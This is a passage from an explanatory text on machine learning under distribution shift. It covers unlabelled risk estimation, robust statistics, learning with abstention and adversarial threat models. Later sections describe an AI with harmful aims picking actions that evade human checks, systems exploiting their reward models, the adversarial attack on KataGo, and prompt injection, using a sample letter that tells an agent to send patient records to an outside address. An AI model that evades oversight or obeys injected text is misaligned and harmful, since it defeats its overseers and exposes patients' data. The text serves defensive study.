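The square root also has a negative solution, $-0.8$. Classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, a model learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and then somebody swaps the meanings of the two names. The unlabelled images stay the same, so no method could detect the swap from them. Steinhardt and Liang therefore compute the lowest risk over all ways of matching the recovered groups to the labels, and call it the *optimistic risk*. It equals the true risk as long as the model still fits the correct labels better than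 any reshuffled ones. If only one of the three classifiers had reversed, its correlations with the other two would be negative and the hospital would notice. A few labelled cases would show whether all three had reversed.

The method also fails when a view carries no information about the label. If the third classifier guesses at random, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are both zero and the formula for $b_1$ becomes $0/0$. At the routine-testing clinic, the test order carries no information about disease, so a hospital that used it as one of its three views could not estimate its error there, which is where following test orders leads to mistakes. Slightly informative views still work in principle, but the number of records required grows without limit as their information about the label approaches zero.

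### The experiments

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. To make each image, they picked a digit, drew three random images of it from MNIST, and took every third pixel from each. This makes the three sets of pixels independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and estimated its risk on 10,000 unlabelled ones whose brightness they had distorted, at strengths from 0 to 10. At strength 5, the distortion multiplies brightness by a factor ranging from about 0.14 at the centre of the image to about 20 at the farthest pixels.

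The estimates were accurate across this range. A hospital would ordinarily rely on the error on held-out training data, but that error is the same at every strength, so it can't be used to detect the shift.

The same equations can train a model on the unlabelled images, starting from a *seed model* that only has to match the digits to the right names on average. The trained model did worse than the unchanged seed model when the distortions were small, probably because of sampling error, but it did far better when they were large, coming close to a model trained with labels on the distorted images. Starting from a seed model trained on only 300 labelled images generally worked too, though less consistently.

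The estimator does well in these results, but they don't test the independence assumption. In a real photograph of a handwritten 4, neighbouring pixels come from the same pen stroke, so three interleaved sets of pixels from one image would be about as dependent as views can be. Steinhardt and Liang call their assumptions "surprisingly weak", but one reviewer for the NIPS conference found the independence assumption rather strong, and another compared it to the assumption behind the Naive Bayes classifier, "which almost never holds".

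### When two views share an error

In the two-label case, the second and third classifiers can be wrong about the same patients more often than chance would predict, even if the true accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 70%. These two classifiers then agree more often, and the formula overestimates their accuracy because it attributes the extra agreement to accuracy rather than to shared errors.

| Patients whom the second and third classifiers both get wrong | Estimate for the first (truth 90%) | Estimate for the second (truth 80%) | Estimate for the third (truth 70%) |
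|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, independent errors | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 81% | 89% | 76% |
| 14% | 76% | 96% | 81% |

In the last row, the best classifier comes out as the worst. More records wouldn't help, because these are the answers with unlimited data.

The hospital wouldn't see that anything was wrong either, since three unknown accuracies can fit three correlations perfectly whether or not the errors are independent. The same problem remains if each test's accuracy can differ between sick and healthy patients. Three yes-or-no tests then produce eight patterns of results, which give seven free proportions for seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and two error rates per test. A fourth test gives 15 free proportions for nine unknowns, which allows some checking of the fit. But Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test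 Accuracy* that the usual checks for misfit don't reliably show which tests depend on which.

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because tuberculosis, influenza and many other infections have no perfect test to compare new ones with. They estimate accuracy from how often imperfect tests agree, using essentially the same independence assumption. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) explains why this assumption tends to fail. Severe cases are easier to detect by any method, so tests tend to miss the same mild ones. Tests that work by the same mechanism fail together. In people without the infection, other parasites can trigger several tests at once. When Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 patients and five tests, four of which shared errors, the independence assumption gave biased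 accuracy estimates, and the stated margins of error too often excluded the true values. They recommend modelling the dependence even when it may be absent, since this reduces precision only slightly.

Modeling dependence helps most when the dependencies are known. In childhood tuberculosis, for example, three laboratory tests are all more likely to be positive in children who carry more bacteria. In Okkaoglu and colleagues' simulations, models with the correct dependencies did much better than independence models, though their performance varied. When the dependencies had to be inferred from the data, models did reasonably well if only sick patients' results were dependent, but had trouble reaching a stable answer in more complicated cases.

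Several AI models would make poor views because their errors are far from independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so picking better models may make the problem worse. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests looking for near-independence among advisers who never communicated, or algorithms with different designs and sources of information. That seems sensible, but advisers who never communicated can still make the same errors. For example, two doctors who have never met may both miss the mild cases.

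The available repairs each require more knowledge or more sources. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence need only hold within finer categories than the label, such as mild and severe disease, if those categories can be distinguished from the views. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, for instance that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes, so any violation reveals an error. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real datasets. This is much better evidence than the composite digits provide, but it applies to problems with several linked labels. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) uses many sources and takes the median of the estimates from different triplets. If most triplets contain no dependent pair, the median limits the harm from the rest.

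In his later comment on Shlegeris's essay, Steinhardt himself cited this method as an example of partial specification, but said its statistical assumptions "are not really reasonable", which made it "way too brittle in practice". He gave no figures, but the table above shows how the method could be brittle, because it allows a huge range of shifts and depends entirely on one condition that may be impossible to check from the data. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had questioned more broadly whether partially specified models can scale beyond simple situations or cautious predictions. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017) also ended by asking whether the assumptions could be weakened.

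### When most of the data is clean

Robust statistics starts from an assumption that is easier to believe, that most of the data is sound. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the data come from

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon\,Q,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of interest and $Q$ can be anything at all. The statistician makes assumptions about $P$, such as that it is normal, and none about $Q$. The aim is to learn about $P$ although nobody has marked which records came from $Q$.

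The mean gives no protection here. Suppose the clinic averages its daily use of test kits over 100 days, and somebody types 10,000 instead of 100 on one of them. The average rises by 99 kits. A larger mistake would move it further, without limit. (Scarf's moment set, by contrast, takes the mean as given.)

The median is much safer. Take $\varepsilon=10\%$ and let $P$ be a standard normal distribution, whose median is 0. The most harmful $Q$ puts all its weight far out on one side, say the right. The median of the mixture is then the point $m$ with half the total weight to its left, and only clean data lie there:

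$$0.9\,\Phi(m)=0.5,\qquad \Phi(m)\approx0.556,\qquad m\approx0.14,$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $m$. No choice of $Q$ can move it further. If the clinic's daily use is normal with a standard deviation of 10 kits, corrupting a tenth of the records moves the median by at most 1.4 kits. The limit rises to 0.32 standard deviations with 20% contamination and 0.97 with 40%, and disappears at 50%, when the clean data no longer form a majority.

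More data can't reduce the 0.14 error. If two normal distributions have the same spread and are centred at 0 and 0.28, an adversary with a 10% share of the data can add to each the probability mass that the other has in excess, making the two mixtures identical. Any estimate must then be off by at least 0.14 for one of them, so the median's guarantee is the best possible in this case. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says more generally that consistent estimation is impossible when the contaminated share stays constant, and calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for that reason. It adds that natural conditions on $Q$ allow better estimates in specific settings.

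*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that taking the median of each variable separately works poorly when there are many variables. If the corrupted records are extreme in 100 independent measurements at once, every median moves by 0.14, and the combined distance is $0.14\times\sqrt{100}=1.4$. Better methods avoid this growth in error. For normal data whose mean is zero in all but a few coordinates, *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) gives the best achievable error as proportional to $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of coordinates.

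DRO gives more weight to an unusual minority of the data, which risks training on errors. A robust estimator under Huber's assumption instead limits the minority's influence, so the model may fail patients with a rare form of the disease. The estimator's guarantee holds even if the model fails these patients, because it covers only the clean distribution $P$.

### Semi-random problems

Computer scientists make a similar division when they analyse algorithms using a *semi-random model*, in which part of a problem is random and an adversary produces the rest. *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (2026) motivates this approach for problems made of many constraints on yes-or-no variables by explaining that algorithms designed for purely random problems can fail completely when somebody adds a tiny fraction of chosen constraints. In the paper's own model, the variables in each constraint are chosen at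 random, and the adversary decides which of them to negate.

An adversary can defeat an algorithm with changes that appear to help it. Suppose an algorithm must recover two groups of people from a record of who has met whom. In the model of *Approximation Algorithms for Semi-random Graph Partitioning Problems* (2012), meetings between the groups arise at random, and the adversary may delete any of those and add or remove meetings within a group. Deleting meetings between groups and adding meetings within groups should make the division clearer, but an algorithm that relies on the random pattern can then fail. *Structured Semidefinite Programming for Recovering Structured Preconditioners* (2023) suggests that an algorithm that fails this way may have overfitted to its assumptions about how the data arose.

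An algorithm designed for one split between chance and adversary can fail if the split is slightly wrong. In the hiring problem, an adversary sets the quality of the candidates, but they arrive in random order, and an employer must accept or reject each one on the spot. One rule is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then take the next one who beats everyone so far. This hires the best candidate with probability about 37%. *Random-Order Models* (2020) points out that the rule hires nobody if the adversary can also place a candidate better than all the others at the start. One response is to design algorithms that do well when the order is random and still have an acceptable worst case when it isn't.

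## Accepting any test input and abstaining when unsure

So far, the model has had to answer every case, which is why the designer had to limit what could change. If the model may pass a case to a doctor instead, the designer no longer has to choose which inputs to treat as adversarial. Any test input may be adversarial, including kinds nobody has imagined, and the model abstains on those it can't label safely. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first guarantees of this sort, motivated by problems like the COVID-19 scans and the spammers' rectangles.

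As they point out, a model that always answers can't have such a guarantee, partly because some inputs may be unfamiliar and partly because an opponent who finds a single input the model gets wrong can send it repeatedly, pushing the error rate towards 100%. For the same reason, deciding what to refuse before seeing any test inputs usually isn't enough, so the learner also receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs.

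### Abstaining where the fitting rules disagree

Suppose the clinic measures a blood marker between 0 and 1, and patients are sick exactly when the marker reaches an unknown threshold. The true threshold is 0.6 and the values are spread evenly, so 40% of patients are sick, as before. Among 1,000 training patients, the highest value in a healthy patient is 0.599 and the lowest in a sick patient is 0.601.

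Every threshold between 0.599 and 0.601 fits the training data. All of them classify a patient with a marker of 0.3 as healthy and one with 0.9 as sick, but they disagree about 0.6. A cautious classifier predicts where they all agree and abstains in the gap. It never makes a mistake, wherever the test inputs come from, because the true threshold is among those that fit.

The classifier also refuses few ordinary patients. A new patient falls in the gap only if their marker is the highest healthy value or the lowest sick value among all 1,001 patients. Each patient is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. But if another clinic sends only patients whose markers lie in the gap, the classifier refuses all of them, and no guarantee could limit those refusals without allowing mistakes.

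For other sets of rules, the learner needs to see the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose patients are sick when the marker lies between *two* unknown values, and no training patient was sick. A narrow range of sickness could lie between any two neighbouring training values, so the rules that fit the training data disagree about almost every new value, and the cautious classifier would refuse nearly everyone. A learner that can see the test inputs can instead refuse those in any gap that contains more than, say, five of them, and predict "healthy" for the rest. The range of sickness lies within one gap, so the learner makes at most five mistakes.

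### PQ learning and its algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general problem *PQ learning*. The training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and the test inputs from an arbitrary distribution $Q$. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. If $f$ is the true label rule, the two quantities to keep small are

$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S].$$

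The first counts mistakes on test inputs, and the second counts refusals of ordinary inputs. A limit on $\mathrm{rej}_P$ also limits refusals on the part of $Q$ that resembles $P$. If some inputs are at most three times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, refusals of those inputs make up at most $3\,\mathrm{rej}_P$ of the test distribution.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that $f$ belongs to a known set of rules $C$ and works as follows.

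1. Choose $h$ from $C$ to fit the labelled training data.
2. Look for another rule in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs in each round, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When it stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs that it still accepts. If $h$ were wrong on more, the true rule $f$ would fit the training data and disagree with $h$ too often, so the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm rarely refuses ordinary inputs because it never refuses a training input, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution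 as the training inputs.

For $n$ training inputs, $n$ test inputs and a set of rules with VC dimension $d$, the guarantee is that $\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, a sample of 1,000 patients gives nearly useless limits of 59% for mistakes and 29% for refusals. With 100,000 patients, the limits are about 6.3% and 3.2%. The threshold classifier did far better because thresholds are unusually easy. For some sets of rules, no learner can make the sum of the mistake and refusal rates shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas without a shift the error shrinks at roughly $d/n$.

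A second version of the theorem covers an opponent who knows the training data, the classifier $h$ and the algorithm, and who picks the test inputs one by one. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model on handwritten lower-case letters, then tested it on data that either repeated letters it had misclassified many times or included capitals. A variant of Rejectron stayed accurate and refused to classify mostly the repeated or capital letters. They call this a proof of concept and say a test on medical scans would be more realistic. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), motivated mainly by Rejectron, develops a practical test of whether a shift is harmful.

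### The label rule stays unguarded

All of this assumes that $f$ is the same in training and in use and belongs to $C$. The first assumption is reasonable for some tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so a new mix of images doesn't change which ones are illegal unless the law also changes.

The assumption fails at the routine-testing clinic. Tested and untested patients were both common in training, so a learner that rarely refuses ordinary patients can't refuse either kind. It still predicts from whether a test was ordered, never abstains, and has the same 58% error as before. The unlabelled records don't help, because they show only that doctors order more tests.

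The second assumption also fails at the original clinic, because no rule based on the test order is right about everyone there. Suppose the best rule in $C$ has an error of up to $\eta$ on both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its rates of mistakes and refusals are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=1\%$, this bound is about 3.5%.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known guarantee for a label rule that changes. They take the rule with the lowest total error over the two distributions. If the learner may refuse a share $\eta$ of ordinary inputs, the limit on mistakes is this rule's error on the new distribution, plus $1/\eta$ times the sum of its training error and the lowest possible training error. For the two clinics, the rule is to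 follow the test order, with errors of 58% and 16%. The limit is then

$$58\%+\frac{16\%+16\%}{\eta},$$

which is at least 90% for every permitted $\eta$.

Abstention can protect against a changed relation between inputs and outcomes if the designer sets a limit on the size of the change. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) considers a choice between two treatments, where abstaining means picking one at random. If the outcomes may shift by up to a fixed Wasserstein distance, the best worst-case policy maximises ordinary value plus a suitable bonus for abstaining. Unlike PQ learning, this approach requires the designer to choose a radius for the allowed shift.

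### Certifying one prediction or a whole test set

Every answer the threshold classifier gave was guaranteed to be correct, which is stronger than a low error rate. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners with this property under arbitrary test distributions. It shows that the best such learner answers exactly where all the rules that fit the training data agree. If two of these rules disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so no learner can guarantee a correct answer.

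The guarantee doesn't require the training and test inputs to overlap. If every training marker lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and every marker at a new clinic is above 0.8, the classifier can label all the new patients as sick with certainty.

How often such a learner can answer depends on what Balcan and colleagues call the *P→Q disagreement coefficient*. For any share $r$, the rules that differ from the true one on at most $r$ of the training distribution disagree with one another on some share of the new distribution. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to $r$ as $r$ varies. With evenly spread markers, these rules are the thresholds within $r$ of 0.6, so they disagree over a width of $2r$ and the ratio is 2. At a clinic with ten times as many patients near 0.6, it is 20. If the training data narrow the threshold down to $r=0.1\%$, the learner may have to refuse 2% of patients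 at that clinic, compared with 0.2% when markers are evenly spread.

This approach has trouble with very flexible models such as large neural networks, which can fit the same training data in many ways that disagree almost everywhere else. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024), which deals with corrupted training data, notes that a similar guarantee becomes vacuous for highly flexible sets of rules and proposes a modified definition. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their learner efficiently for neural networks.

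A coarser approach is to accept or reject the whole test set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets two conditions that must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the test distribution. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept. The learner may still reject a harmless shift, since it is only required to accept when the two distributions match.

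One of their methods compares the training and test inputs by the average of each measurement, of each product of two measurements, and so on up to some degree. If any average differs much, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts from its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the averages match, two polynomial rules that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs. The method works for rules that such polynomials can approximate closely from above and below.

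Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets yields one for refusing single inputs, and vice versa, even though refusing single inputs looks much harder. A learner that rejects a test set has distinguished it from the training set, so the researchers can use the learner to build a weak test for single inputs. By applying such tests repeatedly, they divide the inputs into three kinds of region. In some regions, the learner accepts, and they use its classifier. Others contain almost only test inputs, and they refuse everything there. The rest contain almost only training inputs, and any prediction will do there because test inputs hardly ever occur.

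### Adversarial inputs in an ordinary sequence

A hospital can't always wait for a batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong prediction and for every abstention on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. The learner isn't told which inputs were inserted.

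For thresholds, an adversary can keep inserting values inside the remaining gap, and a learner that must answer then makes mistakes in a constant share of rounds. The cautious classifier abstains inside the gap and makes no mistakes. The inserted inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap. The $n$-th ordinary patient falls into it with probability at most $2/n$, so the classifier is expected to abstain on at most about 14 of the first 1,000 ordinary patients.

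For richer sets of rules, a learner has to risk some mistakes. If it knows the ordinary distribution, it can work out how much uncertainty about the rule would remain after each possible label. It abstains if a lot would remain either way, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. A mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty, so there can't be many. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that over $T$ rounds, for any $\beta>0$,

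$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{ordinary abstentions}]\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

With $d=1$ and $\beta=T=1{,}000$, this allows 24 mistakes and two expected abstentions. A hospital that considers mistakes worse than abstentions would still prefer the cautious classifier.

Not knowing the ordinary distribution makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs a set of rules with VC dimension 1 for which mistakes and ordinary abstentions together must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the total can grow more slowly than $T$ for every set of finite VC dimension. For the same kind of adversary, Blanchard and colleagues then showed that a learner can keep mistakes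 to the order of $T^\alpha$ and expected ordinary abstentions to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. In general, no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence from real data, in a setting with different assumptions. When a stream of questions switched abruptly from one dataset to another, the proposed method kept its error rate under control, while a comparison method's error rate jumped. However, the guarantee covers only the stream as a whole. With the two datasets mixed, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on one and 5% to 7% on the other.

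### The cost of abstaining

An opponent who can't cause mistakes may still cause refusals and so deny people service, but can't easily get ordinary inputs refused. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, even against an opponent who knows everything about the model, unaltered inputs that the model refuses make up at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the test set. In the threshold example, suppose someone adds 9,000 forged records with markers in the gap to 1,000 real patient records. The classifier refuses all the forgeries and, on average, fewer than two of the real records.

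This answers only half of the objection. Someone at the hospital must now review about 9,000 records without knowing which are forged, and the theory does not account for that work. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that a model may refuse members of some groups more often than others, and that the option of refusing gives designers an excuse not to collect representative data. They advise against using PQ learning to guess gender from photographs, where existing systems do badly on dark-skinned faces.

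The computation may also be infeasible. Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is intractable in the worst case even for simple sets of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses a weaker subroutine and shows that PQ learning requires it. The equivalence that Klivans and Patel's group proved extends the difficulty to rejecting whole test sets. Even for *halfspaces*, which compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold, an efficient method that works for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable.

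There are two ways around this. A learner can handle halfspaces efficiently if, before seeing the test set, it can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. Alternatively, the designer can assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) used this kind of assumption to give the first fully efficient PQ algorithms for halfspaces and other basic sets of rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the approach to rules of the form "sick if every fact on at least one of these $s$ lists holds". With $d$ yes-or-no facts, all combinations equally likely in training, they cut the running time from roughly $d^{\sqrt s}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. The test inputs can still be anything, but the designer now has to trust an assumption about the training distribution, and the facts in hospital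 records are rarely independent and evenly split between yes and no.

Some tasks have nobody to defer to, and this is the objection that is hardest to answer with a better algorithm. Blanchard and colleagues take their main example from computer processors, which guess which way a program will branch and start work early. Abstaining there means waiting for the answer, which slows the processor slightly. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver in unfamiliar weather, which only helps if the driver is ready to take over. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ-style abstention to systems that imitate an expert's actions, which abstain by stopping. Stopping may be safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a car in fast traffic.

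A designer can at least compare the harm of a refusal with the harm of a mistake. When the rules that fit the data disagree about an input, a coin toss is wrong half the time, whichever rule is true. Abstaining on that input improves the worst case only if a refusal does less than half as much harm as a mistake.

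## Guarding the inputs an opponent can control

If a model refuses every doubtful input, someone has to handle the refusals, so a designer may prefer a narrower target. A designer who takes the security position asks who might search for inputs that make the system fail, and which parts of the input that person can change. Only those parts get worst-case treatment. Nobody is choosing the other parts to cause failures, so for those the designer only needs to estimate how often failures occur.

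### When one bad input is enough

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris separates two reasons for expecting the worst that people often mix up. One is that an opponent is optimising against you, so it matters whether any bad input exists, because the opponent will look for it. The other is that many of the possible outcomes are bad even though nobody is searching for them, so it matters how common the bad ones are.

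His examples come from AI alignment. Suppose an AI system with harmful aims proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden problems. The checks can fail even if only a tiny share of possible actions would get past them, because the system will choose from that share. The algorithm that trains a model doesn't search for harmful models in this way, so if half the models it could produce are safe, there is about a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

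Now take a diagnostic model that fails on one possible record in a million, and suppose that real patients' records are random draws. Among 1,000 patients, the chance of even one failure is 0.1%. But suppose someone wants a false diagnosis and can submit invented records. Blind guessing finds a failure within $k$ tries with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^k,$$

which is 63% for a million tries and 95% for three million. A search guided by the model's scores may need far fewer. After one success, the person can keep submitting the same record.

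A partial repair may also help less against an opponent than it helps ordinary patients. If the designer removes nine-tenths of the failures, ordinary patients encounter a tenth as many. An opponent searching blindly needs ten times as many tries, which may take very little effort, and one with a guided search may find a failure almost as easily as before.

Even very strong systems can lose to an opponent that searches for their weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of their games. FAR.AI's researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are designed specifically to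 withstand an opponent.

The opponent can be the AI system being trained. The same essay rates training methods by how able and how motivated the trained system would be to exploit the models that train or check it. A system trained to maximise the score from another model gets a high risk rating, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour that the scoring model overrates. A system trained to imitate examples gets a lower rating. The essay calls these ratings subjective.

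A bad input matters only to the extent that someone can find it. If the hospital limits each person to 1,000 submissions, one person searching at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one. So the designer also has to make assumptions about the opponent.

### What a threat model specifies

A threat model sets out the assumptions made about an opponent. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe the opponent's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and computing effort. The permitted changes determine the perturbation set.

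An opponent's knowledge of the model and its defences can range from complete, called *white-box* access, to none. Researchers often assume white-box access even when real opponents would have less. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

Limiting what an opponent can change makes the problem solvable. As Schwinn and colleagues point out, an opponent with no limits can usually get past any defence. Someone who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog can always get the answer "dog" from a classifier that is working correctly. With photographs, researchers can set a maximum change per pixel. Text has no comparable measure, because a one-word edit can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Most studies of attacks on language models set no limit.

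Schwinn and colleagues observed in early 2025 that people were better at attacking language models than automated methods were. A low attack success rate in an automated test may therefore reflect a weak search for attacks rather than a robust model.

### Putting a price on each change

Fraud detectors and credit models work on tables of features such as income, e-mail address and type of phone. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures a change to these features by how much money it would cost the attacker instead of by distance, since distance means little for a change such as switching from an Android phone to an iPhone.

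Let $c_i(x_i,x_i')$ be the cost of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and let $g(x)$ be the opponent's gain if the altered record gets through. An opponent who wants a profit of at least $\tau$ attacks only if

$$g(x)-\sum_i c_i(x_i,x_i')\ \ge\ \tau .$$

A feature that nobody can change has an infinite cost, so the designer can trust it as far as this opponent is concerned.

The clinic's model reads a single feature, the test order. Suppose a "sick" result brings a patient a $500 insurance payment, and a forger sells fake test orders. Out of 1,000 patients, 480 are healthy and have no order. If a fake costs $600, none of them can profit, and the error stays at 16%. If it costs $50, all 480 can. If they all buy one, the model is wrong about every healthy patient and the 40 sick patients without an order, and the error rises to 64%. Once more than 240 people buy fakes, the hospital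 would make fewer errors by predicting "healthy" for everyone. It could also keep its model and make forgery more expensive, for instance by checking each order with the doctor.

Kireev and colleagues tested attacks on real datasets, using estimated prices for changes to the data. For card fraud, they assumed an opponent could change the device type for $0.10, the e-mail domain for $0.20 and the payment card type for $20. Attacks with a budget of $10 fooled three undefended models on an average of 45% of the transactions the models had classified correctly. That budget doesn't cover changing the card type, so these attacks cost at most $0.30 each. Attacks on the most vulnerable model, a neural network, succeeded on nearly every test transaction, with an average profit of $125.

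The simplest defence is to remove every feature that the opponent can change. The table shows what this does to accuracy when nobody attacks.

| Task | All features | Without changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan default | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For bots, there is almost no accuracy to lose, and Kireev and colleagues did not investigate further. The loan model loses most of its advantage over guessing because they treated 28 of its 33 features as changeable.

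Experiments on fraud and loan data used *adversarial training*, which replaces training records with the most damaging versions an opponent could afford. It worked when the designer's estimate of the opponent's budget was about right, but an opponent with $1,000 could still make large profits when the designer had planned for $10. Assuming the same budget for every loan application could even raise the opponent's profit. Assuming a budget that grew with the size of the loan protected better against opponents who cared about profit, and about as well against those with a fixed budget.

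The designer needs only a lower bound on the opponent's costs, since a model that withstands attacks at those costs also withstands them if they cost more. The results still depend on the assumed prices. Some came from illegal online markets, but others, such as $1,000 for faking a degree, were illustrative. No actual fraudsters took part, so the study shows that the defence can work against the opponents it describes, but not how closely they resemble real ones.

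### Instructions hidden in documents

A language-model *agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox or a calendar. Suppose the clinic has one that reads referral letters, sends e-mail and books appointments. The model receives both the doctor's request and the letters as text, and a letter can contain a sentence phrased as an instruction, such as one to send patients' records to an outside address.

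This is *prompt injection*, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as crafting inputs that make a language model follow unintended instructions. The injection is *indirect* if the instructions are in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The opponent then controls the letters but not the doctor's request. Nobody can list every dangerous wording, so designers try to limit the effects that a letter's text can have.

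The *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks input channels by authority. It trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in retrieved text. The protection depends on how reliably the model has learned this ranking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks got past a combination of the instruction hierarchy and a related training method 100% of the time. In the same study, attacks got past 12 other defences without guarantees about as easily.

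Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that relying entirely on such defences "is not an option" in security-critical applications. They point to GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant that uses read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval to use others.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) doesn't depend on a model detecting an injection. For example, a doctor might ask an agent to summarise today's letters and send the summary to a colleague.

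1. A *privileged* model receives the doctor's request but not the letters. It writes a short program that fetches the letters, obtains a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the summary, a *quarantined* model reads the letters and writes it. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its output.

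An instruction in a letter can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before either model read the letter.

Some programs must take important values from the letters, such as a reply address. An opponent could then supply a false address without altering the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and can block the call.

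### Labels that follow the data

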